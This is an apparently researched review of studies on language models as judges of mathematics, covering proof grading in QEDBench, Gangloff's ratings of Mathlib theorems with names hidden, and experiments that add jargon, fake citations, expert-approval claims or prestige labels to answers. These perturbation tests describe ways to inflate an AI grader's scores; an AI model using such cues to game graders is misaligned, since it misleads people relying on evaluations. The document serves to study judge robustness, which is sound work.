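Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) studied notation directly in *QEDBENCH*, though in judgments of correctness rather than importance. They collected 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics problems across ten fields and had five AI models attempt each one. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem's proofs where possible, and a third resolved disagreements.

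The experts used the scores 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A complete proof earned 1, a proof with a small oversight 0.9, and a proof with one contained error 0.75. Gonzalez and colleagues counted 0.9 or more as a pass. Seven judge models graded the same proofs on the same scale, using a marking guide for each problem. They graded once with the experts' guide, which allowed standard graduate theorems, and once with a stricter guide that penalised advanced tools used without derivation.

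The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro came closer to the experts, passing 74.1% overall, but it passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. When Gonzalez and colleagues also let judges write a critique, the judges often identified serious flaws but still gave a generous score.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether proofs earned credit for looking mathematical by correlating each proof's score with its LaTeX density. LaTeX is the typesetting system mathematicians use to write formulas, so a proof full of its symbols and commands looks technical. They report correlations for three judges, and the square of each correlation is the share of the variation in scores that density accounts for.

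| Judge | Correlation between LaTeX density and score | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Max | +0.169 | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.157 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.036 | 0.1% |

The correlations are statistically significant for Qwen and Llama (p < 0.0001) but not for GPT-5.2 Pro (p = 0.065). Even for Qwen, density explains only about 3% of the variation in scores. If density and score followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.169 would give the denser of two randomly chosen proofs the higher score about 55% of the time.

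Gonzalez and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as evidence that models are susceptible to "proof by intimidation", in which a dense presentation earns credit whether or not the argument works. But a correlation alone cannot separate the effect of density from that of quality. The better proofs may have contained more formulas, or some fields may both use more notation and have easier problems.

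GPT-5.2 Pro's result makes these explanations less likely. All the judges graded the same proofs, and GPT-5.2 Pro's scores followed the experts' fairly closely (r = 0.69). If the denser proofs had been better, its scores should have risen with density too, unless it also marked dense proofs down by enough to cancel the difference. Comparing proofs with the same expert score would be a more direct check. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for expert scores when testing whether judges favour proofs from their own model family, and found effects of at most about 0.03 points. They describe no such control in their analysis of density.

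Length is another possible confounder. Gonzalez and colleagues also examined it, but report correlations only for density. Length is hard to interpret, because a proof may be long because it is padded or because its approach requires many steps. Petrov and colleagues found that choosing the shorter of two solutions matched people's judgment of which was more concise only 42.3% of the time.

A smaller inspection by hand supports the idea that polished proofs mislead model graders. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, examined 20 cases where scores for a proof disagreed especially widely. In 80% of them, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. A reference solution, they concluded, helps a grader tell fluent writing from correct mathematics, but a judge of importance has none.

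### From looking hard to seeming interesting

Together, the two studies suggest how dense notation could raise ratings of interest. A model may judge mathematics to be more difficult when the notation is dense, then rate it as more interesting because its judgments of difficulty and interest are positively correlated. The evidence for each step is incomplete, and the experiments on correctness measure neither.

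Two positive correlations also need not produce a third. Let a be the correlation between notation and a model's difficulty ratings, and b the correlation between its difficulty and interest ratings. If both are positive, notation and interest are certain to have a positive correlation only when

a² + b² > 1.

Notation would have to account for more than 10% of the variation in difficulty ratings for a reasoning model with b² = 0.9, and more than 53% at the human mean of b² = 0.47. Nobody appears to have measured a for theorems. In An and Wang's questions, length distinguished the easy, medium and hard labels, but the presence of LaTeX did not. The closest evidence on perceived difficulty therefore points to length more than notation.

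The link between difficulty and interest may also be perfectly reasonable. Mishra and colleagues' problems differed in real difficulty, and 28 + 13 is both easy and dull because there is nothing in it to discover. To isolate apparent difficulty, a researcher would need problems that look harder without containing another idea. One of their pairs comes close:

- 9901 · 101 − 99 · 10101
- 999001 · 1001 − 999 · 1001001

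Both equal 2, for the same reason. Setting x = 100 in the following identity gives the original problem, and x = 1000 gives the variant:

(x² − x + 1)(x + 1) − (x − 1)(x² + x + 1) = (x³ + 1) − (x³ − 1) = 2.

The variant has larger numbers and takes longer to multiply out, but the idea that makes the problem interesting is the same. A judge that consistently preferred such variants would be rewarding apparent difficulty, or at least extra arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues' correlations combine all 18 problems, and a single pair could not establish a general preference.

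School problems may also be a poor guide to research mathematics. The four reasoning models tended to write longer chains of reasoning for school contest problems they rated as more interesting, but this pattern disappeared on the Olympiad problems. Mishra and colleagues suggest that understanding a hard problem takes so much reasoning that any difference due to interest becomes negligible. Gangloff's ratings cover theorems from a Lean library, which are closer to what a judge of research mathematics would see.

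Llama 4 Maverick, which appears in both studies, showed a strong link between difficulty and interest (R² = 0.88) and gave denser proofs higher scores. The link was almost as strong for GPT-5 (R² = 0.86), but its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, did not score denser proofs higher. The two GPT versions may differ, but the comparison suggests that a model can associate difficulty with interest without favoring dense notation.

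## Ratings of theorems with their names hidden

Gangloff had language models rate the importance of theorems in Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for Lean, and compared the ratings with the theorems mathematicians had already singled out. This task differs from rating contest problems or grading proofs because the judge must pick out the important theorems from a large number of correct ones. The study appears to be the closest published test of models as judges of mathematical importance. Gangloff also hid the theorems' names from the models, which removes one prestige cue but leaves others in place.

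### Three records of what mathematicians value

Nobody has rated the whole of Mathlib by hand, so Gangloff used traces that mathematicians leave in the course of other work. For 237,115 hand-written theorems, the study records three of them:

- A theorem counts as marked if the documentation at the top of its file lists it among the main results. There are 3,205 of these.
- A theorem counts as listed if at least one of four lists links to it. The lists are Wiedijk's 100 theorems for comparing proof assistants, a much longer list drawn from Wikipedia, an overview of the library, and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
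- A theorem counts as named if its own comment calls it by a name, such as "the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality". There are 1,684 of these.

Buzzard (2025), in *spaces after section headings in module docstrings*, quotes a typical list of main results from a file on number fields (finite extensions of the rational numbers). The list includes the Hermite–Minkowski theorem that every number field larger than the rationals has a discriminant, an integer attached to the field, with absolute value greater than 2.

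These records partly reflect documentation habits. The Lean community's *Documentation style* makes the section on main statements optional, so a theorem may be unmarked only because its file has no such section. Gangloff's search for names also picks up phrases like "Key technical lemma", but restricting it to the 1,098 results named after a person did not change the conclusions.

Any two of the three records share only 3% to 10% of the theorems that appear in either. The records also differ from a count of how often other proofs use a theorem. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) compares results that their authors declared as a "theorem" with those declared as a "lemma". The theorems had 1.47 times as many citations from other proofs, but 48,177 of them, over a third, had none.

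Prestige can influence mathematicians' choices too. Gangloff acknowledges that people cite, name and list a result by a well-known author more often than an equally interesting result by someone less visible. If mathematicians also favour theorems about fashionable objects, a judge with the same preference will agree with them and look accurate. Comparing a judge's ratings with citations, named theorems and lists therefore cannot reveal a bias that the judge shares with mathematicians.

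### One digit, averaged over its probabilities

The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Its prompt described it as an expert research mathematician and contained a theorem, followed by the question "how significant or central would working mathematicians consider it?" The model had to answer with a single digit, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for "a famous landmark theorem". Because the top of the scale mentions fame, a judge that recognises a famous theorem and scores it highly is answering the question correctly. A trivial fact about a famous object should still score close to 0.

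Gangloff did not use the digit that the model would have written. Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Gangloff took the probabilities p(d) of the digits d among the 20 likeliest first pieces and calculated

score = Σ d · p(d) ÷ Σ p(d).

Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to the digit 3, 0.3 to 4 and 0.1 to 5. The score is the weighted average, 3.5. If a change of wording moved 0.1 of the probability from 3 to 4, the score would rise to 3.6, although the most likely digit would still be 3. The average can therefore show the effect of a prestige cue that is too weak to change the written answer.

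Averaging also tends to make judges more accurate on other tasks. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the average beat the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found that scores weighted by probability usually did better. Gangloff's judge could not reason in writing before it answered, but this may matter less than it seems. In the 2025 experiments, judges whose scores were averaged did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

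### What anonymisation hides

Every theorem in Lean has an identifier, and some identifiers reveal how well known the theorem is. Gangloff's example is "fermat_little", for Fermat's little theorem. The study replaced these names with a placeholder before any language model saw the theorem. This anonymisation serves as a control, because a model cannot respond directly to a name it never sees.

Researchers have good reason to worry that names bias models' judgments. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a model reviewed identical manuscripts with and without their authors' identities. When it saw the identities, it recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often, a drop of about a quarter of the average rate. It also gave papers from less prestigious institutions lower quality scores in every field.

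Hiding names can also remove information that a judge needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had a model estimate the risk of a credit downgrade from transcripts of companies' conference calls, with and without anonymisation. The original transcripts gave better predictions, even for calls held after the model's training data ended, whose outcomes could not have been in that data. Wu and colleagues give the example of 10,000 layoffs, which suggest deepening trouble at a struggling retailer but may suggest disciplined management at a profitable technology company. Without the name and the number, the two announcements read the same. Nearly 60% of the loss came from passages that the model still cited as evidence but interpreted differently.

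A theorem's own name is much safer to remove, because the statement already contains the whole mathematical claim. Removing the name takes away only evidence of the theorem's reputation, which Gangloff wanted to hide.

Gangloff describes replacing only the names of theorems, but a Lean statement also names the objects it is about. For example, one theorem in Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* has the statement "riemannZeta (-2 * (n + 1)) = 0", which means that the zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis is about the others. A judge would still see Riemann's name after anonymisation. The name is part of the theorem's content, but it might still lead the judge to overrate a routine fact.

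Fermat's Last Theorem provides a cleaner example. Mathlib's *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* sets up the claim separately for each exponent. "FermatLastTheoremFor n" means that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are nonzero natural numbers. *First Reductions Of The Problem*, part of a formal proof of the full theorem, includes the case n = 3. The *Documentation Verification Report* for the same Mathlib file also lists a theorem for n = 0. With their names hidden, the two would look like this:

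- theorem thm : FermatLastTheoremFor 3
- theorem thm : FermatLastTheoremFor 0

The n = 3 case of Fermat's Last Theorem takes a substantial argument to prove. When n = 0, every power equals 1, so the theorem reduces to the fact that 1 + 1 is not 1. A judge that gave both cases a high score would be responding to the famous name. Gangloff's results combine thousands of theorems, so they do not show how often this happens.

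Replacing "FermatLastTheoremFor" with a meaningless placeholder would cause the problem that Wu and colleagues found, because it would hide the theorem's content. Replacing it with its definition would keep the content and remove the name, but the judge might still recognise the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models can often identify a company from masked text.

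### How well the ratings match

Gangloff compared the judge with 15 features that a computer can calculate once a theorem has a proof. Some describe the statement, including its length, number of hypotheses, and surprisal, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Others describe the proof, including its length relative to the statement, the range of subfields it draws on, and its dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of earlier results it depends on. Gangloff fitted a logistic regression to weight the features and tested it on files not used to fit it.

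The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which here is the probability that it ranks a theorem people singled out above one from the same subfield that they did not single out.

| Predictor | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Computed features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge and features together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| Dependency height alone | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |

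The judge did well although Gangloff had not trained it on the three records, whereas the regression learned from them. However, Gangloff notes that the judge's original training data may have included Mathlib's list files, which would give it an advantage on listed theorems. Combining the judge and the features did better than either alone, so each provided information that the other lacked.

A general language model assigned lower surprisal to a theorem on one of the lists than to an unlisted one in about 70% of pairs. Named theorems showed the same pattern, but marked theorems showed almost none of it. Famous statements may look familiar because textbooks repeat them. If a judge relies on familiarity, rewriting a classic theorem in unusual notation could lower its score, whereas a prestige cue is supposed to raise it.

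Comparing theorems only within a subfield prevents a predictor from scoring well just because some subfields have more main results than others. It also hides any uniform bias toward a subfield. If a judge added two points to the rating of every theorem in algebraic geometry, the order of the theorems within that subfield and its AUROC would not change, but those theorems could place much higher in a single ranking of all mathematics.

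### Adding the proof, and knowledge of the canon

The first comparison unfairly favored the features, because many of them come from the proof and the judge was given only the statement. Gangloff therefore also gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, which raised its AUROC by 0.03 to 0.05.

| Record | Features | Judge, shown the proof | Features minus judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
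| Marked | 0.748 | 0.761 | −0.013 (−0.029 to 0.002) |
| Listed | 0.775 | 0.820 | −0.045 (−0.091 to −0.009) |
| Named | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.018 (−0.008 to 0.037) |

The judge led clearly on the curated lists and roughly tied on marked theorems. On named theorems it trailed slightly, but the interval includes zero. Elsewhere in the paper, Gangloff puts this deficit at 0.023, which is also small, with an interval that excludes zero, but doesn't say which version of the judge the figure describes.

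Gangloff concludes that the judge led on the lists because it had learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks, rather than because it had memorized famous statements. Memorization should have produced the largest lead on the lists of landmark theorems, no lead on the undergraduate curriculum, and a lead on named theorems, which tend to be well known. But the judge's lead was about the same on every list, between 0.046 and 0.061, and it had no lead on named theorems. Knowledge of the canon is knowledge about the mathematical community, and it can't be obtained by measuring a statement or its proof. It may include the history of a problem, such as how long it stayed open.

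The argument is weaker for the undergraduate curriculum than for the named theorems. Undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a model that had memorized well-known statements would probably have memorized these too. One of the other lists comes from Wikipedia, which is commonly included in language models' training data.

Gangloff also used earlier versions of the lists to test how well the judge and the features could predict which unlisted theorems curators would add later. For additions made after January 2025, the judge reached an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.844 for the features. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its training data could not have included those additions to the list files. The data could still have included the theorems themselves, since most later additions were classical results. The additions it ranked highly included Roth's theorem, by which any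 set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers has three evenly spaced members.

Knowing the canon is useful, but could also make a judge vulnerable to prestige cues. A judge might recognise Roth's theorem, or it might have learned that statements about evenly spaced numbers often belong to important work. Either would raise its score for Roth's theorem, but only the second would raise its score for a trivial statement in the same vocabulary. Gangloff's comparison of lists cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

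### Papers the judge could not have read

Memory is a smaller problem for new mathematics. Gangloff collected papers posted between November 2025 and August 2026, after the release of the judge and the models that measured surprisal. In 1,418 of them, some results appeared in the introduction and others only later. Gangloff tested whether the judge ranked the results in the introduction above the others from the same paper.

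The judge's AUROC was 0.702 on the new papers, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010–2018 in the same categories. The features' AUROC was also higher on the new papers, at 0.590 compared with 0.526. If the judge had depended on having read the papers, it should have done worse on the new ones.

Gangloff attributes the improvement to the older source files, which are often incomplete. This explains the features' improvement better than the judge's, because the judge rated statements without their proofs. The two sets of papers may also differ in other ways. If the comparisons in the new set are easier, they could hide a small loss from the judge not remembering those papers, so the test makes a large effect of memory unlikely but cannot rule out a small one.

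The judge's success on the new papers is also weak evidence about whether it relied on vocabulary. Those papers stated new theorems in mostly familiar words, so a judge could apply associations it had learned between words and importance to a paper it had never seen. Authors may also word a theorem for the introduction more carefully than a lemma deep in the paper. If so, some of the judge's success could come from presentation.

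### Dull variants of real theorems

In the study's hardest test, the judge had to distinguish close variants of a theorem from the original, which people had singled out. Gangloff had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct write four types of "dull" variants. The examples in the table are illustrations based on Fermat's little theorem: if p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by p.

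| Type | Illustration | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | The same claim for a = 2 only | 51% |
| Weakening | The square of aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 | 48% |
| Generalisation | Every positive power of aᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 | 25% |
| Trivial variant | p divides aᵖ⁻¹ − 1 | 58% |

Lean checked that each variant was a valid statement and discarded any that were the same as the original by definition. An automated prover then tried to prove the rest, with the original theorem as a hint, and the table gives its success rate. Each real theorem and its proved variants formed one of 1,467 groups, which had a median of six candidates. Gangloff counted how often each method ranked the real theorem first.

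| Method | All variants | Without trivial variants |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21% | 26% |
| Judge | 34% | 45% |
| Features, weighted to predict marked theorems | 28% | 37% |
| Features, refitted on other groups of variants | 55% | 62% |
| Refitted features without the file's earlier text | 33% | not reported |

With their original weights, the features did worse than the judge. Those weights reflected the library as a whole, where main results tend to have longer statements than small lemmas. Within these groups, weakenings and generalisations were usually longer than the real theorem, so favouring length tended to rank them above it. A judge that relied on prestigious vocabulary could fail in the same way.

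With refitted weights, the features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, but nearly all of their success came from surprisal given the text before the theorem in its file. Mathlib's contributors write that text to prepare for the theorem they have already decided to include. If the two lemmas just before the theorem together imply it, the theorem will be more predictable to a language model than a variant, however interesting either is.

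Gangloff confirmed this leak by comparing singled-out theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same files. When a language model read both after the text that preceded the theorem, the theorem was less surprising in 70% of pairs. When it read each after its own preceding text, the figure fell to 54%. A refit without these context features ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of all groups, about the same as the judge's 34%.

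Even that remaining success did not generalise, because the features had captured patterns in how the model wrote the variants. Gangloff also removed the counts of a theorem's arguments, which reveal how the model built a variant, and tested the remaining features on a type of variant left out of training. They ranked the real theorem above a weakening in 55% of pairs and above a generalisation in 56%, barely better than chance. They ranked it above a specialisation in only 16%.

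The judge's 45% is better than it looks, because it had to beat several variants at once. As a rough conversion, suppose the judge chooses among a real theorem with weight r and k variants with weight 1 each, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Then

1 ÷ (1 + k) = 0.26 and r ÷ (r + k) = 0.45,

which gives k ≈ 2.8 and r ≈ 2.3. In a direct comparison with one variant, the judge would choose the real theorem with probability r ÷ (r + 1), or about 70%.

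This is the best evidence in the study that the judge responds to more than vocabulary. A theorem and its variants mention nearly the same objects, so a judge that only counted prestigious words would have little basis for choosing between them. However, the same model wrote and judged the variants. The 45% figure understates its ability if it favours its own writing, but may overstate it if the same idea of a dull theorem guided both tasks. Nobody rated the variants by hand, and some may not be dull. For example, Euler's theorem generalises Fermat's little theorem to divisors that are not prime, and a judge could reasonably prefer it.

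### Little variation in wording

In Gangloff's study, content varied across the library, while presentation stayed close to Mathlib's house style. A perturbation test instead varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Gangloff did not set out to compare wordings of the same theorem. A trivial variant could restate a theorem in other words, but it was meant to be dull rather than impressive. The formal statements all used Lean's notation, with no praise and no introduction linking the result to a famous problem. Of the four kinds of prestige cue, only fashionable objects could vary much, and they varied together with the theorems.

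A moderate effect of wording could also go unnoticed in the AUROC. Take the judge's 0.767 on named theorems, and suppose that 10% of the variation in its scores, among named and unnamed theorems alike, came from wording that had nothing to do with importance. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, removing that variation would raise the AUROC to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.767) ÷ √0.9) ≈ 0.779,

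where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The gain of 0.012 is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.02 that Gangloff reports for the features on the same theorems.

Gangloff repeated the ratings with one other judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also an open model from 2024. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.895, so the main results are not peculiar to Qwen. But a bias that both models share would not show up in this comparison. Newer models can probably recall more of the canon, which would raise their AUROC even if they were no less sensitive to wording.

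## Experiments that add jargon, authority or prestige to ordinary answers

Researchers have run many perturbation tests on model judges, but mostly with everyday questions and general ratings of quality. Four recent studies added jargon, citations, claims of expert approval or prestigious sources to answers. An author could add similar cues to a theorem.

Correlations are a weak substitute for experiments that add jargon to an answer. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), an answer's technicality predicted model judges' preferences with 63.7% accuracy, and its readability predicted them with 62.0%. Good answers may well be both technical and readable, so these figures don't show whether a judge would reward technical words in an answer that doesn't need them.

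### Why researchers rewrite each text twice

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of answers: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They had GPT-4o answer each question and then rewrite the answer to strengthen one feature. Their example of jargon starts with a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. In the altered version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and promotes "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells.

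Comparing the original with the rewritten answer would be misleading, because a model that adds jargon may also correct typos, change the tone or tidy the formatting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a second rewrite to cancel these side effects. The rewriter turns the jargon version back into plain language, and the judge compares the two rewritten texts. Suppose a judge adds two points for jargon and one for correct spelling:

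| Text | Jargon | Correct spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 5 |
| First rewrite | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| Second rewrite | No | Yes | 6 |

The effect of jargon is two points, which is the difference between the two rewrites. The three-point difference between the original and the first rewrite overstates it.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average under two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the rewriter must be as likely to fix typos when it adds jargon as when it removes it. The effects on the score must also be additive, so correct spelling must change the score by the same amount with or without jargon.

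The assumption about direction would often fail in mathematics. For example, "A continuous function on a nonempty compact set of real numbers has a maximum" is a theorem. If the rewriter replaced "compact" with the more familiar "bounded", the statement would be false, because f(x) = x on 0 < x < 1 gets as close to 1 as you like without reaching it. Adding jargon risks different errors, such as using a term that doesn't quite apply, and the two kinds of error would not cancel. A mathematical version of the test would therefore have to check that both texts state the same theorem.

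Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to change nothing else when it lengthened an answer or gave it more structure, but their instructions for jargon did not include this restriction. They asked for one version with terminology suited to a technical audience and another in language that a non-expert could easily understand, so the two could differ in substance as well as vocabulary. In the exercise example, only the technical version mentions fat cells.

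### Skew and miscalibration

To compare models with people, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. Participants recruited online voted on four of the features. Three of the authors voted on vagueness, where most questions were about research on language processing.

Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the altered text. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's. This rate can be larger than the gap between the model's skew and the human skew, because it compares the two sets of choices pair by pair.

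Suppose a judge prefers the jargon version in pairs 1 to 6 of ten, while people prefer it in only two. The judge's skew is 60%, people's is 20%, and the gap is 40 points. If people chose jargon in pairs 1 and 2, the judge disagrees with them on pairs 3 to 6, so its miscalibration rate is 40%. If they chose it in pairs 9 and 10, the judge disagrees with them on eight pairs, so the rate is 80%. Choosing by coin toss would give an average rate of 50%, whatever people preferred.

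Bharadwaj and colleagues first tested four reward models, which score answers and are commonly used to train chatbots. Their average miscalibration rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for structure. The reward models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, so this skew was mostly harmless.

For jargon, the skew was only 47.5%. The reward models did not generally prefer jargon, but people preferred it in just 20.9% of pairs. If the models' choices had been unrelated to people's, the expected miscalibration rate would have been

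0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + (1 − 0.475) × 0.209 ≈ 0.49.

The observed rate was slightly higher, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would find the jargon acceptable. They did prefer vague answers, with a skew of about 61%.

The human majorities were often narrow. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 77.3% agreement on jargon, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear majority were split two to one. A different group of voters would have reversed some of these results, so even an excellent judge would have shown some miscalibration.

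The reward models may have learned their tolerance of jargon from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. Jargon was weakly associated with better answers in that sample, much as the vocabulary of fashionable fields is associated with important mathematics.

Bharadwaj and colleagues got different results when they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare pairs of answers. These evaluators work more like the judges that rank theorems. Their miscalibration was largest for length and vagueness, and they preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Jargon was not among their most serious problems. The high miscalibration rate for jargon is therefore weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would behave when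 prompted to rank conjectures.

Both kinds of judge had trouble with vague answers, and this result may be the better guide to how models judge grand framing. The instruction asked for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" without much detail, and that description would also fit many claims about deep connections across mathematics. However, the vague answers lost specific information, whereas an author can add a grand sentence to a theorem without removing anything.

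People's dislike of jargon probably carries over to mathematics even less well. Online participants compared answers to everyday questions, for which plain language is usually enough. Mathematicians might prefer "compact" to any everyday substitute but still object to an unnecessary mention of sheaves in a theorem about even numbers. Their overall preference for or against jargon would depend on how many of the technical terms in a test were necessary.

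### Citations and expert approval

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, a set of tests for twelve biases. To test for authority bias, they started with 500 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove or weaken appeals to authority in the better answer and add them to the worse one. In the paper's illustration, the worse answer cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)" for the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

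Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the altered answers, and Zhou and colleagues kept the 380 pairs in which it still preferred the better one. Two doctoral students checked 12 of these pairs and concluded that the better answer was still better in all of them.

The error rate is the share of pairs a judge ranked correctly before the change that it then got wrong. If it ranked 80 pairs correctly and then got 8 of those wrong, its rate would be 10%. The table also includes concreteness, the closest of the twelve biases to jargon. It covers added numbers, details and complex terminology.

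| Judge | Authority | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.2% | 45.5% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 28.9% | 30.7% |

The strongest general-purpose models were rarely misled. JudgeLM-7B had the highest error rate for authority in the table, although its developers had trained it specifically to evaluate answers. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the pattern suggests that current models would be harder to mislead with a fake citation.

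Even the low rates may partly reflect inconsistency. A judge whose verdicts sometimes vary at random will get some previously correct pairs wrong without being biased. Across all twelve tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 judgments from right to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to right. Zhou and colleagues do not report these counts separately for authority.

Filtering out pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the answer with added citations could make similar judges look more robust than they are. In some of these pairs, the rewrite may have improved the answer. In others, the citations may have biased Gemini's judgment. Discarding both kinds removes some of the most persuasive fake citations from the test.

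Citations also have a different role in mathematics, where a proof can depend on a cited theorem and removing the citation may leave a gap. A fake citation, by contrast, resembles an unexplained link to a famous problem. A judge can reject the claim about 0.11 by comparing two numbers, but it can't use a similar calculation to check whether a lemma "sheds light" on a conjecture.

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how appeals to authority affect judgments of mathematical correctness, rather than importance. They added sentences such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" to incorrect solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to college mathematics. Each judge scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

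In the main comparison of four judges on six sets of problems, the appeal to authority raised the average score in 18 of 24 cases, by an average of 2.49% in those cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of competition problems rose from 4.20 to 4.45, but Qwen 2.5 72B's average on a set of simple word problems fell from 2.62 to 2.58. GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Qwen models accounted for 17 of the 18 increases, and the fourth judge accounted for one.

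These results show that an irrelevant sentence can affect a judge even when the mathematics contains an error the judge could find. The effect on judgments of importance could be larger, since Inglis and Mejia-Ramos found that authority influenced mathematicians mainly when the argument left them uncertain. But an expert's genuine opinion that a theorem matters is legitimate evidence. A test would have to tell the judge to ignore such opinions, or use names that provide no information about the theorem.

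### Favourable and unfavourable labels

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured seven types of cue on answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Each type had a favourable version, marked plus, and an unfavourable version, marked minus. The signs describe the added cue, not the change in score. For instance, "Prestige+" means that the answer began with "GPT-4:", and "Prestige−" that it began with "GPT-2:".

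The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored answers from 1 to 10 and gave the unaltered ones an average of 5.84.

| Type | Favourable cue (+) | Change in score | Unfavourable cue (−) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" | −0.38 |
| Authority | Invented academic citation | +0.02 | Notes that citations are missing | −0.79 |
| Sentiment | A few scholarly terms | +0.17 | Emotional language | −0.07 |
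| Verbosity | Extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Refinement | "Carefully revised" | +0.77 | "Raw AI output" | −0.57 |
| Bandwagon | Most reviewers approved | −0.46 | Most reviewers disapproved | −1.56 |
| Diversity | Author from a positively perceived group | −0.19 | Author described as an extremist | −0.94 |

Favourable prestige and authority cues made almost no difference overall. Telling the judge that most reviewers had approved of an answer lowered its average score on all nine benchmarks. Xu and colleagues do not explain why, though the judge may have treated the note as irrelevant or as an attempt to influence it. A test of prestige cues should therefore check for both higher and lower scores.

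The favourable authority cue also lowered the average score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only by 0.08 points. Xu and colleagues caution against treating differences below 0.15 as significant, so this is weak evidence of a penalty. It is safer to conclude that the fake citation had no detectable benefit for mathematics of this kind.

The scholarly terms are the closest thing in the study to jargon, although they are labelled "sentiment". In the paper's example, an answer that moss and trees are typically found in a forest is changed to say they are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome". This is slightly wrong, because taxonomy classifies organisms, not habitats. Such terms raised scores by about 0.3 points on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, but by only 0.02 on GSM8K.

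That difference could mean that scholarly language works better when an answer is harder to check or when such language suits the subject. Both are true of research mathematics, so the result for school mathematics may understate the effect there. Human raters found the altered answers about as good as the originals, with an average of 2.97 on a scale where 3 meant equal quality, so the increases on academic questions are unlikely to reflect a general improvement in the answers.

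Other judges also reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Favourable cues raised scores by an average of between 0.02 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.24 for Llama-3.1-8B. This average overstates how much favourable cues help, because it leaves out the bandwagon and diversity cues, which lowered Llama's scores. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

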